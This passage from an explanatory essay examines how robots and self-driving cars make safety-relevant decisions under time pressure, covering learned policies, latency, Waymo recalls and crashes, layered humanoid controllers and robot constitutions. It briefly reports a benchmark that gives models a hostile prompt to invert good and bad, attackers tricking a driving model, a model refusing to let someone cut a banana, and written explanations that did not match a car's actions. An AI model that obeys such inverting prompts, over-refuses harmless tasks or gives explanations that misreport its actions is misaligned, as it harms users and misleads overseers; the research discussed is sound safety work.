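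The theoretical results about moral rules still hold for learned policies. A network of fixed size can't carry out a search that doubles in length with every extra action. If the right answer depends on such a search, the network produces whatever suited similar scenes in training, which may be wrong. A robot with a learned policy may therefore make an error where one with written rules might have been delayed, and the error is harder to notice.

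A network's running time is nearly constant, but it varies because other programs share the processor. The small ACAS Xu networks, for example, were occasionally far slower than average on a desktop computer. A network with a fixed-size input can also process only a limited number of road users, which raises the earlier question of whom to leave out.

### Networks that need many passes

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. A robot that reasons in words therefore takes longer the more it writes.

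Other networks refine a plan in steps. With *flow matching*, a common method, the network starts from a list of random numbers A and moves it towards a sensible plan in n small steps:

A ← A + v(A, o, τ)/n

Here o is the robot's observation, τ is how far the refinement has progressed, and v is the direction the network has learned to move in. The total time is n times that of a single pass, and it stays constant because the designers fix n.

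The table compares these designs on the simplifying assumption that every pass takes 2 milliseconds.

| What the network does | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1 | 2 ms |
| Refines a whole path in 10 steps | 10 | 20 ms |
| Writes 20 tokens of reasoning, then refines a path | 30 | 60 ms |
| Writes a path of 64 points as text, two tokens each | 128 | 256 ms |
| Writes 200 tokens of reasoning, then refines a path | 210 | 420 ms |

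The longest of these would miss the deadline of 370 milliseconds in the earlier example of a car and a pedestrian.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes a short explanation linking what the cameras show to a driving decision. A separate decoder then uses flow matching to produce a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. In road tests, the whole process took 99 milliseconds. That is fast enough for many emergencies, but it isn't a proven worst-case execution time. Designers who want one have to cap the length of the explanation.

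The reasoning seems to be worth the time. In NVIDIA's own tests, the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only predicts paths. It also left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters in simulation.

### From camera images to steering

In an *end-to-end* system, jointly trained networks turn raw sensor data into the car's movements without hand-designed steps for perception, prediction and planning. Such a system doesn't have to label an object before reacting to it, so in principle it could have avoided the error in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's track each time it relabelled her. But after a crash, investigators would have no log of labels to examine.

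Tesla moved its city driving to this design with version 12 of its software in 2024. According to the release notes, a single network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

Waymo, which runs a large driverless taxi service in the United States, combines learned networks with separate checks. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a fast component that merges camera, lidar and radar data, a slower language-based component for scenes that need more interpretation, and software that validates the results while the car drives. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explains the fast component using the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where he says "milliseconds really matter."

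As its title suggests, the article plays down the differences between the two companies, but Waymo stresses them. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best models "still hallucinate". He is talking about competitors, but anyone who relies on a network without separate checks has to answer the same objection.

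### Robots that move while they compute

Robot arms use similar networks called *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" into movements. An arm that takes 50 commands a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls it "practically unattainable" for such models to finish computing within one control step.

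The usual remedy is *action chunking*, in which the network plans a series of movements at once and the robot carries them out one by one. If the robot waits for the series to end before it plans the next, it stands still in the meantime. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, developed a way to avoid the pause. Suppose that planning takes 100 milliseconds, or five commands. The method in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) then works like this:

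1. A background program starts planning the next series while the arm is still carrying out the current one.
2. From recent delays, it cautiously estimates how many commands the arm will execute before the new series is ready, here five.
3. It treats those five as fixed, since the arm will already have executed them, and has the network fill in the rest to match.
4. The arm switches to the new series as soon as it is ready.

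Without step 3, the arm would jerk from one plan to the other if the old one led left around an obstacle and the new one led right.

With this method the arm always has a next command, so in a narrow sense it never misses a deadline. But the command may rest on old information. If a hand appears just after the network has received its images, the arm won't respond until the next round of planning has started and finished. The longest delay is therefore

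(s + d)·Δt

where s is the number of commands from the start of one round to the start of the next, d the number that the arm executes during planning, and Δt the time per command. With d = 5 and Δt = 20 milliseconds, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels this far before it reacts:

| Commands between rounds (s) | Longest delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 600 ms | 15 cm |
| 10 | 300 ms | 7.5 cm |
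| 5 | 200 ms | 5 cm |

Replanning more often helps only until the computer is planning all the time, which happens here at s = 5. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* predicts that the effect of the delay will grow as models get larger and control gets faster. A separate rule that stops the arm when a person comes too close doesn't have to wait for the network, which is one reason to keep runtime assurance around a learned policy.

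### Where the value judgement went

A designer can point to the number in a following-distance rule that settles a conflict between interests. In a learned policy, the equivalent choices are in the rewards, the demonstrations and the selection of data.

Suppose designers train a simulated car by giving it 1 point for each second it saves and deducting C points for a collision. A manoeuvre that saves two seconds then raises the expected score if its probability of causing a collision is below 2/C. If C is a million, training favours accepting any collision risk below 1 in 500,000 to save two seconds. The designers made that value judgement when they chose C, although they never wrote it as a rule.

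When a network learns from demonstrations, its value judgements come from the recorded drivers. *Alpamayo-R1* points out that imitation is "only a proxy" for the goals that motivated the expert. A driver who slows for children and one who slows for a speed camera can produce the same recording, and a network trained on it may learn either habit.

Demonstrations can also conflict. If half the recorded drivers swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, a network that minimises its average squared error will steer between the two, straight at the obstacle, like the e-puck that headed for the gap between two people in danger. Flow matching avoids this because the random starting numbers lead to one complete manoeuvre or the other. If 60% of the drivers went left, the policy will go left about 60% of the time. When the two manoeuvres endanger different people, the drivers' habits determine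 whose safety comes first.

Engineers also choose how much each example counts in training. If 20 out of 10 million training clips show a child running into the road, those clips make up 0.0002% of the data. Repeating each one 1,000 times raises their share to about 0.2%. The network will probably handle such cases better, but its ordinary driving may get worse, and no measurement can determine how much worse is acceptable.

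As part of training, NVIDIA had another AI model grade the car's written reasoning. By that model's grades, the reasoning improved by 45% and its consistency with the chosen path improved by 37%. So before this training, the explanation often didn't match what the car was going to do. A policy that produces written explanations is easier to question than one that doesn't, but those explanations are weaker evidence than a rule that controls the car.

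### Testing in place of reading

An inspector can read the ranking in a rulebook, and a theorem prover can check the RSS formula, but engineers mostly have to test how a large network behaves. If a policy passes n independent tests of one kind of situation, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate there is below about 3/n. To show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and strictly speaking as many again after retraining.

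A software update can unintentionally upset a robot's priorities. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a fault in 3,067 vehicles that could make them stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no such trouble until an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. In some cars, the software then treated the car as blocking the bus and gave moving out of the way priority over staying stopped.

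Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether the predictor was learned, but retraining a network carries the same risk. The cars had already stopped, so they had plenty of time, and "Stay where you are while the stop arm is out" is an easy rule to apply once a car has recognised the arm.

Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November 2025, about six weeks after the first known case. It reported no collisions. A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. In at least one later case, a person made the mistake. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a car in Austin that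 stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

*Alpamayo-R1* calls policies trained by imitation "brittle" in unusual, safety-critical situations, where there are few examples to learn from. Waymo's cars have also had trouble with some unusual situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Both measures are narrow rules about where and when not to drive. A month later, nearly 4,000 robotaxis were recalled after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).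 Waymo's system is a hybrid, so learning alone may not be to blame for these faults.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The girl got out of the last of five cars queueing at a stop sign and hurried across the road between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

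The other speeds come from Waymo, whose *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. It attributes this figure to a peer-reviewed model but doesn't name the model or show a calculation. The NTSB's account doesn't include an impact speed.

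If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, the difference between 6 and 14 mph means the car started braking about a quarter of a second earlier than the simulated human. This is an advantage of fast software, if Waymo's figures are right.

But the comparison may leave out how fast the car approached. In published studies, Waymo has used NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of an attentive driver. The model copies the automated car's driving until the conflict begins and simulates only the human's reaction. If the company used NIEON here, the simulated human also approached at 17 mph.

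A slightly slower approach could have prevented the collision. Equally hard braking over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. On Waymo's figures, with speeds in mph, that reduction was at least 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 mph is only 225, so a car travelling at that speed and braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped before it reached the girl. The simulated human brakes later, which reduces the square by only 17² − 14² = 93. By the same rough estimate, an attentive human approaching at 9 mph (9² = 81) would also have stopped in time.

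The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, so the car's 17 mph was legal, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car showed "appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Whoever designed or trained the car's behaviour near schools had to weigh journey time against a child's safety, and had far longer than a quarter of a second to do it.

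The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its account on 3 March 2026. In November, The Straits Times mentioned the NHTSA investigation but did not report an outcome.

### What crash statistics can answer

Defenders of learned driving reply that it shouldn't be judged by individual accidents, because human drivers also hit children and do so far more often per mile. Their best support comes from comparisons between Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison, which covered 7.1 million miles and found that the driverless cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

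Kristofer Kusano and colleagues extended this to 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Of the eleven crash types they studied, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, with 96% fewer injury crashes. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 92%. Waymo's own figures, for more than 170 million miles up to December 2025, show reductions of 82 to 92% across three measures of severity.

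Most of these authors work for Waymo, but insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars with modern assistance systems. Insurers lose money if they misjudge such risks. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* looks only at the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes overall, they should make up a smaller share of the total, and its results suggest that they do.

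Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. About 1.25 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the 3/n rule, even a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive 240 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026.

The statistics also combine a car's ability to stay out of danger, for instance by keeping to the speed limit, with its ability to react well once it is in danger. The objection about speed concerns only the reaction. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, using 16 simulated emergencies based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the NIEON model prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84%. The margin is only two collisions,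 but no real driver is as consistently attentive as the model, so this is decent evidence that software can react well enough in at least some deadly situations.

Waymo's record is weaker evidence for replacing written rules altogether. Waymo checks its networks' output while the car drives, so its record supports learned policies with such checks more than unchecked ones.

Averages also don't show how a policy divides harm between people. Suppose human drivers injure 200 people over some distance, and two policies each injure 40 over the same distance. One injures 30 pedestrians and 10 passengers, and the other injures 10 pedestrians and 30 passengers. Both reduce injuries by 80%, but they prioritise different people. Kusano and colleagues' breakdown by crash type would show a difference this large. But if a direct conflict between a passenger and a pedestrian occurred once in 10 million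 miles, their data would contain about six cases, far too few to tell whom the policy prioritises.

De Freitas and colleagues' argument applies here, since conflicts this rare contribute little to the total harm. A policy that prevents 160 of 200 injuries is worth having even if nobody has settled the six hard cases. Still, people whom a car might sacrifice in such a case can reasonably ask to know the priority beforehand, and they can't learn it from a low crash rate.

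## Pairing a slow reasoner with a fast controller

Programs that reason about harm in words are slower than learned policies but easier to question. Many robot designers now use both. The slow program is meant to work out what the robot should be doing while the fast one keeps it moving safely. Using both means accepting premise 3 of the objection, that a judgement can take longer than the time available, but someone or something still has to control the robot until the judgement is ready.

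### Act now, review later

In his Robohub article, Benjamin Kuipers recommends simple rules for urgent moments, but he doesn't expect them to be right every time. He wants the robot to learn from people's criticism and its own later analysis, and to replace bad rules with better ones. It must also be able to explain its decisions, since people can't usefully criticise a choice they don't understand.

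Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, turns this into an architecture that works at three speeds:

1. Fast responses to familiar patterns, which may be wrong.
2. Slower analysis of how those responses turned out.
3. Still slower learning, by single robots and by society as a whole.

Kuipers takes his example of the slower analysis from medicine. To model one treatment decision properly, experts list the possible outcomes, search the literature for their probabilities and interview the patient about which outcomes matter most. He considers this impossible in an emergency but useful afterwards for checking whether a quick decision was justified.

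The review comes too late to help anyone hurt by the first mistake. Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever someone steps in front of it, and one day it stops on a tram line. Its makers can write a better rule that night ("clear the tracks before stopping") and copy it to every similar robot, but until they do, every robot has the same fault. If 1,000 robots each meet this situation once in ten years, the fleet meets it 100 times a year. Waymo took about six weeks to start correcting its school bus fault. With the same delay, about 12 more delivery robots would stop on tram lines.

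In 2016, Kuipers thought that robots might one day, perhaps far in the future, deliberate carefully within milliseconds. NVIDIA's driving model, which takes 99 milliseconds per decision, is a step in that direction.

### How people judge under pressure

Kuipers's proposal resembles the psychologist Joshua Greene's *dual-process theory* of human moral judgement. Greene argues that fast emotional reactions tend to support judgements based on duties and rights, such as refusing to push the man off the footbridge, while slower, controlled reasoning tends to support utilitarian ones. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings for ordinary shots and a manual mode for unusual ones.

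In 2008, Greene and colleagues tested the theory by asking volunteers to judge dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of hiding villagers. In some trials, the volunteers also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button at every 5. This slowed their utilitarian answers by roughly three-quarters of a second but didn't slow their other answers, as expected if only utilitarian answers need controlled reasoning. However, the digit task didn't make utilitarian answers less common.

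Critics have attacked several parts of the theory. In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed response times from Greene's first brain-scanning study and found that the pattern came from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone rejected the proposed action. Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who accept sacrificing one person to save several don't show more concern for the greater good in other settings. In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer under time pressure and then for a considered one. Most people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time, so they had not needed to deliberate to reach it.

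Engineers can build a robot with a fast part and a slow part even if the human mind doesn't work that way. But the theory doesn't show that the combination will judge well in an emergency. The extra delay in the 2008 experiment alone was twice the 370 milliseconds the car in the earlier example had in total. Greene's fast process also has some moral content, because it makes people recoil from pushing a man to his death, but a robot's fast controller has such a reaction only if its makers put it there.

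### The layers of a humanoid robot

Psychologists often call the fast process System 1 and the slow one System 2. Figure's *Helix* uses the same names for two neural networks in a humanoid robot that the company presented in early 2025. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version with a third network, System 0, beneath the other two.

| Layer | Runs per second | Weights | What it produces |
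|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7–9 | 7 billion | a list of numbers that encodes the intended behaviour |
| System 1 | 200 | 80 million | target positions for the body |
| System 0 | 1,000 | 10 million | commands to the motors |

The sizes of Systems 1 and 2 and the rate of System 2 are from the first version. Figure doesn't give a new rate for System 2.

System 2 takes in camera images, the robot's own posture and a command such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". It writes its list of numbers into a shared memory and starts again. Without waiting for System 2, System 1 takes in newer images, reads whatever list is in the memory and calculates the next movement. In the later version, System 0 keeps the robot balanced while it follows System 1's targets, a job that previously took 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

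Figure's engineers trained System 1 to work with slightly outdated guidance. They gave the two networks images from different moments, with a gap that matched the delay on the real robot, so that System 1 could learn to combine older guidance with a newer view of the scene.

The later robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute demonstration. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the footage took. The demonstration shows that layers with very different speeds can work together on a household task, but not how reliably they do so or what happens when a person gets in the way.

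### How old the guidance gets

If System 2 runs 8 times a second, it delivers new guidance every 125 milliseconds, and System 1 calculates 25 movements between deliveries. Just before the next delivery, the guidance in the memory has been there for 125 milliseconds.

The images behind it are older still, because System 2 needs time to process them. If it handles one set of images at a time without a break, processing takes another 125 milliseconds. A child who runs into the kitchen at the wrong moment would affect the guidance only after a quarter of a second:

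| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | System 2 takes in a set of images |
| 1 ms | The child comes into view |
| 125 ms | System 2 delivers guidance that ignores the child, and takes in new images |
| 250 ms | System 2 delivers the first guidance that could take the child into account |

A child moving at 3 metres a second covers 75 centimetres in a quarter of a second. In that time, System 1, the fast controller, calculates about 50 movements using guidance from before the child appeared.

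System 1 does receive images of the child much sooner, but its response depends on its training, about 500 hours of people operating robots by remote control. It may have learned to keep the robot's arms away from people if the operators did so, but if nobody ran into the room during a recording, it may carry on towards the counter. As with action chunking, the robot always has a next movement, so an onlooker may not notice that it is acting on an outdated intention.

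The delay could also become longer than in training. If an overheating processor slowed System 2 to twice a second, the worst-case delay would grow from a quarter of a second to a full second. If System 2 crashed, the last list would stay in the memory indefinitely. A simple timer, which Figure doesn't mention, could make the robot slow down or stop once the guidance passed a certain age.

Splitting the robot's knowledge between two networks has another drawback. *Fast-in-Slow*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, criticises earlier designs because their fast network can't make full use of what the slow one learned from the internet. For example, the slow network may have learned that steam means a pan is hot, while the fast network that moves the pan lacks that information. People also can't read the list of numbers, which makes it hard for the robot to explain itself in the way Kuipers wants.

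Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* divides the work between a reasoning model, which makes plans and coordinates with people, and an action model, which moves the robot. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the reasoning model can work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that this model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear.

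The model's timing is much coarser than a safety engineer would want. Innovation Post reports that it identified when to stop or finish an action with 91.3% accuracy, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. Those errors may be early as well as late, but if the factory arm from the earlier example took 0.96 seconds to react instead of 0.1, it would have to stay at least 4.03 metres from people instead of 1.79. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory would still need the ordinary distance rule.

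### Rules written in ordinary language

A reasoning model that understands English can also take its rules in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a set of such rules a *robot constitution*. Engineers use one by putting its text before each question they ask the model. This removes Singer's objection that nobody knows how to program Asimov's laws, though the model still has to work out what "harm" means in each scene.

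The Google DeepMind team had AI models write most of the rules from examples:

1. A model looks at an ordinary photo from a home or office and suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The first model invents situations and instructions for the new picture, some harmless and some not, and writes rules against the bad ones. One result was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
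4. Another program combines the rules and leaves out those that repeat or contradict earlier ones.

The team then improved the rules by looking for exceptions. A model generates a case in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law refers to minimising harm. This process is a fast, automated form of the review that Kuipers recommends, and it happens before anyone gets hurt.

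To test constitutions, the team created the *ASIMOV benchmark*, a collection of scenes and instructions. The model says whether an instruction is undesirable or breaks its constitution, and scores a point when its answer matches human raters' judgement. In half of the comparison, the model also received a hostile prompt to treat good as bad and bad as good but keep obeying its constitution.

| Rules | Characters | Normal prompt | Hostile prompt | Average |
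|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Under the normal prompt, the best constitution added only about four percentage points. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, which Sermanet and colleagues think may reflect the model's own sense of right and wrong more than the rule. Detailed rules helped much more when the model had been told to be bad, because checking "Do not exit the fenced area" requires no view about what is good. (The model without rules also had to answer a vaguer question, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.)

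Long constitutions take time to process. Sermanet and colleagues warn that the longest one adds a lot of latency, but they don't say how much. At four characters per token, that constitution is about 74,500 tokens long, against 3,100 for the set of 32 rules. A computer that processed 10,000 tokens a second would need 7.5 seconds for the first and 0.3 seconds for the second. Since the rules stay the same from one question to the next, engineers can avoid most of this delay by processing the text once and storing the result, though the model still has to examine each new scene.

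The rules can also block harmless actions. In a live demonstration over a video call, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also refused to let someone cut a banana because it judged the banana to be fragile.

### Tests without a deadline

The first ASIMOV benchmark measures only whether an answer is right. It has no time limit, so a model that took a minute over each question would score the same as one that gave the same answers in a tenth of a second. Sermanet and colleagues found that asking the model to reason step by step improved its answers but took more computation.

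The second version comes closer to the objection. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made 287 short videos of scenes that could turn dangerous, based on hospital injury reports. In 94 of them, somebody faces a realistic injury. For one question, a model must identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, which is the deadline in the sense used here. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56% of the videos.

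That error is hard to judge, because people also disagree about the last moment. Jindal and colleagues kept only videos in which the human raters' answers had a standard deviation below one second. More seriously, the question tests only whether a model can locate the deadline, not whether it can meet it, and the paper states no limit on how long a model may take to answer. The question is also in the past tense, about a clip that shows how the danger developed, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to act before it can see what happens next.

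The results show a trade-off between speed and judgement. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the type of risk in written scenes 92.3% of the time on average, while the smaller, faster models that would fit on a robot generally did worse. Jindal and colleagues also tested whether models respected limits such as a maximum weight or a gripper that must not touch hot objects. Every model they compared broke the limits in more than 30% of cases, and extra thinking time helped the small models most.

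Better training can reduce the trade-off. The team used only 200 additional examples to teach a robotics model to list the objects in a picture, check each against the limit and then answer. It broke the limits less often than any of the other models, and its reasoning became half as long. Teaching a model what to check can apparently make it both quicker and safer, at least in a narrow task with the same few steps each time.

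In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, for reasoning models that direct an action model. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* explains that it tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and reports impossible tasks. Google also lists monitoring the surroundings and asking people for clarification among the abilities it covers, but not answering within a set time. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a newer action model in November and named safety among its improvements. High scores on these benchmarks are evidence that a slow reasoner can often recognise danger, which is compatible with the objection.

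### Who ends the deliberation

Designers have to decide whether the fast controller should wait for the slow reasoner. In Helix it never does. Sermanet and colleagues instead propose a separate "safety brain" that checks every instruction against the constitution before it reaches the robot's body. They have not built the complete system, but they tried the check on seven self-driving car commands from an earlier study in which attackers had tricked a model into dangerous driving. With some constitutions, the checker caught all seven. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a checker that misses a third of such commands would still catch all seven about 6% of the time, and one that rejected every command would always catch them.

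A check also takes time, say half a second. If the robot needs ten seconds to carry the bowls to the counter, checking that instruction first makes the task only 5% longer. But the checker can't approve each movement separately if the robot makes 200 a second, because that leaves 5 milliseconds for each. The robot therefore has to act on an approval that may be ten seconds old, and a child can enter the kitchen one second after the checker gave it.

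If the slow reasoner keeps deliberating during the task, something must decide when to stop it. Letting the reasoner decide is risky, because working out whether to continue also takes time. The stopping rules for anytime algorithms help only if the robot has a good estimate of its deadline, and the 0.75-second average error in the ASIMOV videos suggests that a reasoning model may not provide one.

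A quick calculation of the time left works better. Suppose a robot carries a hot pan at 1 metre per second, and a person 2 metres away walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. They will meet in 2/2.6 = 0.77 seconds. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the slow reasoner has 0.47 seconds left, and the fast controller can recalculate this 200 times a second from measured distances. When the time runs out, the controller stops the robot, whatever the reasoner is doing. A hard-coded rule with a fixed fallback action therefore ends the deliberation.

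Pairing a slow reasoner with a fast controller works only if what the controller does on its own is acceptable without a value judgement. One sensible arrangement lets the controller slow down or stop on its own, but requires the reasoner's approval to start again or to do anything irreversible, such as pouring boiling water. Gemini's humanoid follows a version of this when it waits for a clear area. Cruise's robotaxi did the reverse when it moved off before remote staff could judge what had happened. But a care robot halfway through lifting a patient out of bed can't just stop, so it needs a different fallback for that task.

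A late judgement can also do harm. If a car is already swerving left when the slow reasoner calculates that right would have been better, changing course may send the car straight ahead into the obstacle. The fast controller therefore needs a commitment rule, like the one that would have helped the e-puck robot, and the late judgement is more useful for the review afterwards.

### Setting limits ahead of time

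The slow reasoner can recognise the kind of place the robot is in and set limits for the fast controller before anything goes wrong. For example, a generated constitution in Sermanet and colleagues' collection contains the rule "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans". When a person enters the room, the reasoner can turn this rule into a maximum speed, and the controller then only has to compare the robot's speed with that limit.

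A lower speed also gives the robot more time to reason. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a child on the pavement might run into the road. If the child runs out when the car is 10 metres away, no computer can prevent a collision by braking, because the car needs 12.1 metres to stop. At 30 km/h it needs only 4.3 metres. After allowing 0.2 seconds for brake pressure to build, the car has about 480 milliseconds to detect the child and decide.

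The reasoner must set the limit early enough for the car to brake. If the car's software first identifies the child from 50 metres away, and the car should slow to 30 km/h by the time it is 10 metres away, it has 40 metres to slow down. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 31 metres. The remaining 9 metres give the reasoner 0.66 seconds to choose the lower speed, which is enough for a reasoner that runs at 8 Hz, because it needs at most a quarter of a second for each judgement.

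The limits can also protect people if the slow reasoner fails. If each limit expires after half a second unless the reasoner renews it, and the fast controller then falls back to its lowest speed, a reasoner crash slows the robot instead of making it dangerous. People can also inspect a speed limit much more easily than Helix's list of numbers.

Limits set in advance depend on warning signs, however, and a child hidden behind a parked van gives the reasoner none. The reasoner could lower the limit beside every parked van, but on a street lined with them the car would hardly ever drive at 50 km/h. Each kilometre at 30 km/h takes 48 seconds longer than at 50 km/h, and somebody has to decide how much delay is acceptable to prevent one injury.

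Speed limits also don't determine whom to help when two people are in danger, so the slow reasoner can keep a conditional plan ready, such as "if both need help, go to the one on the left", and update it as people move around. At 8 Hz, the plan would be based on images at most a quarter of a second old. The robot could act on the plan immediately but, like the e-puck robot, would still need a rule for ties.
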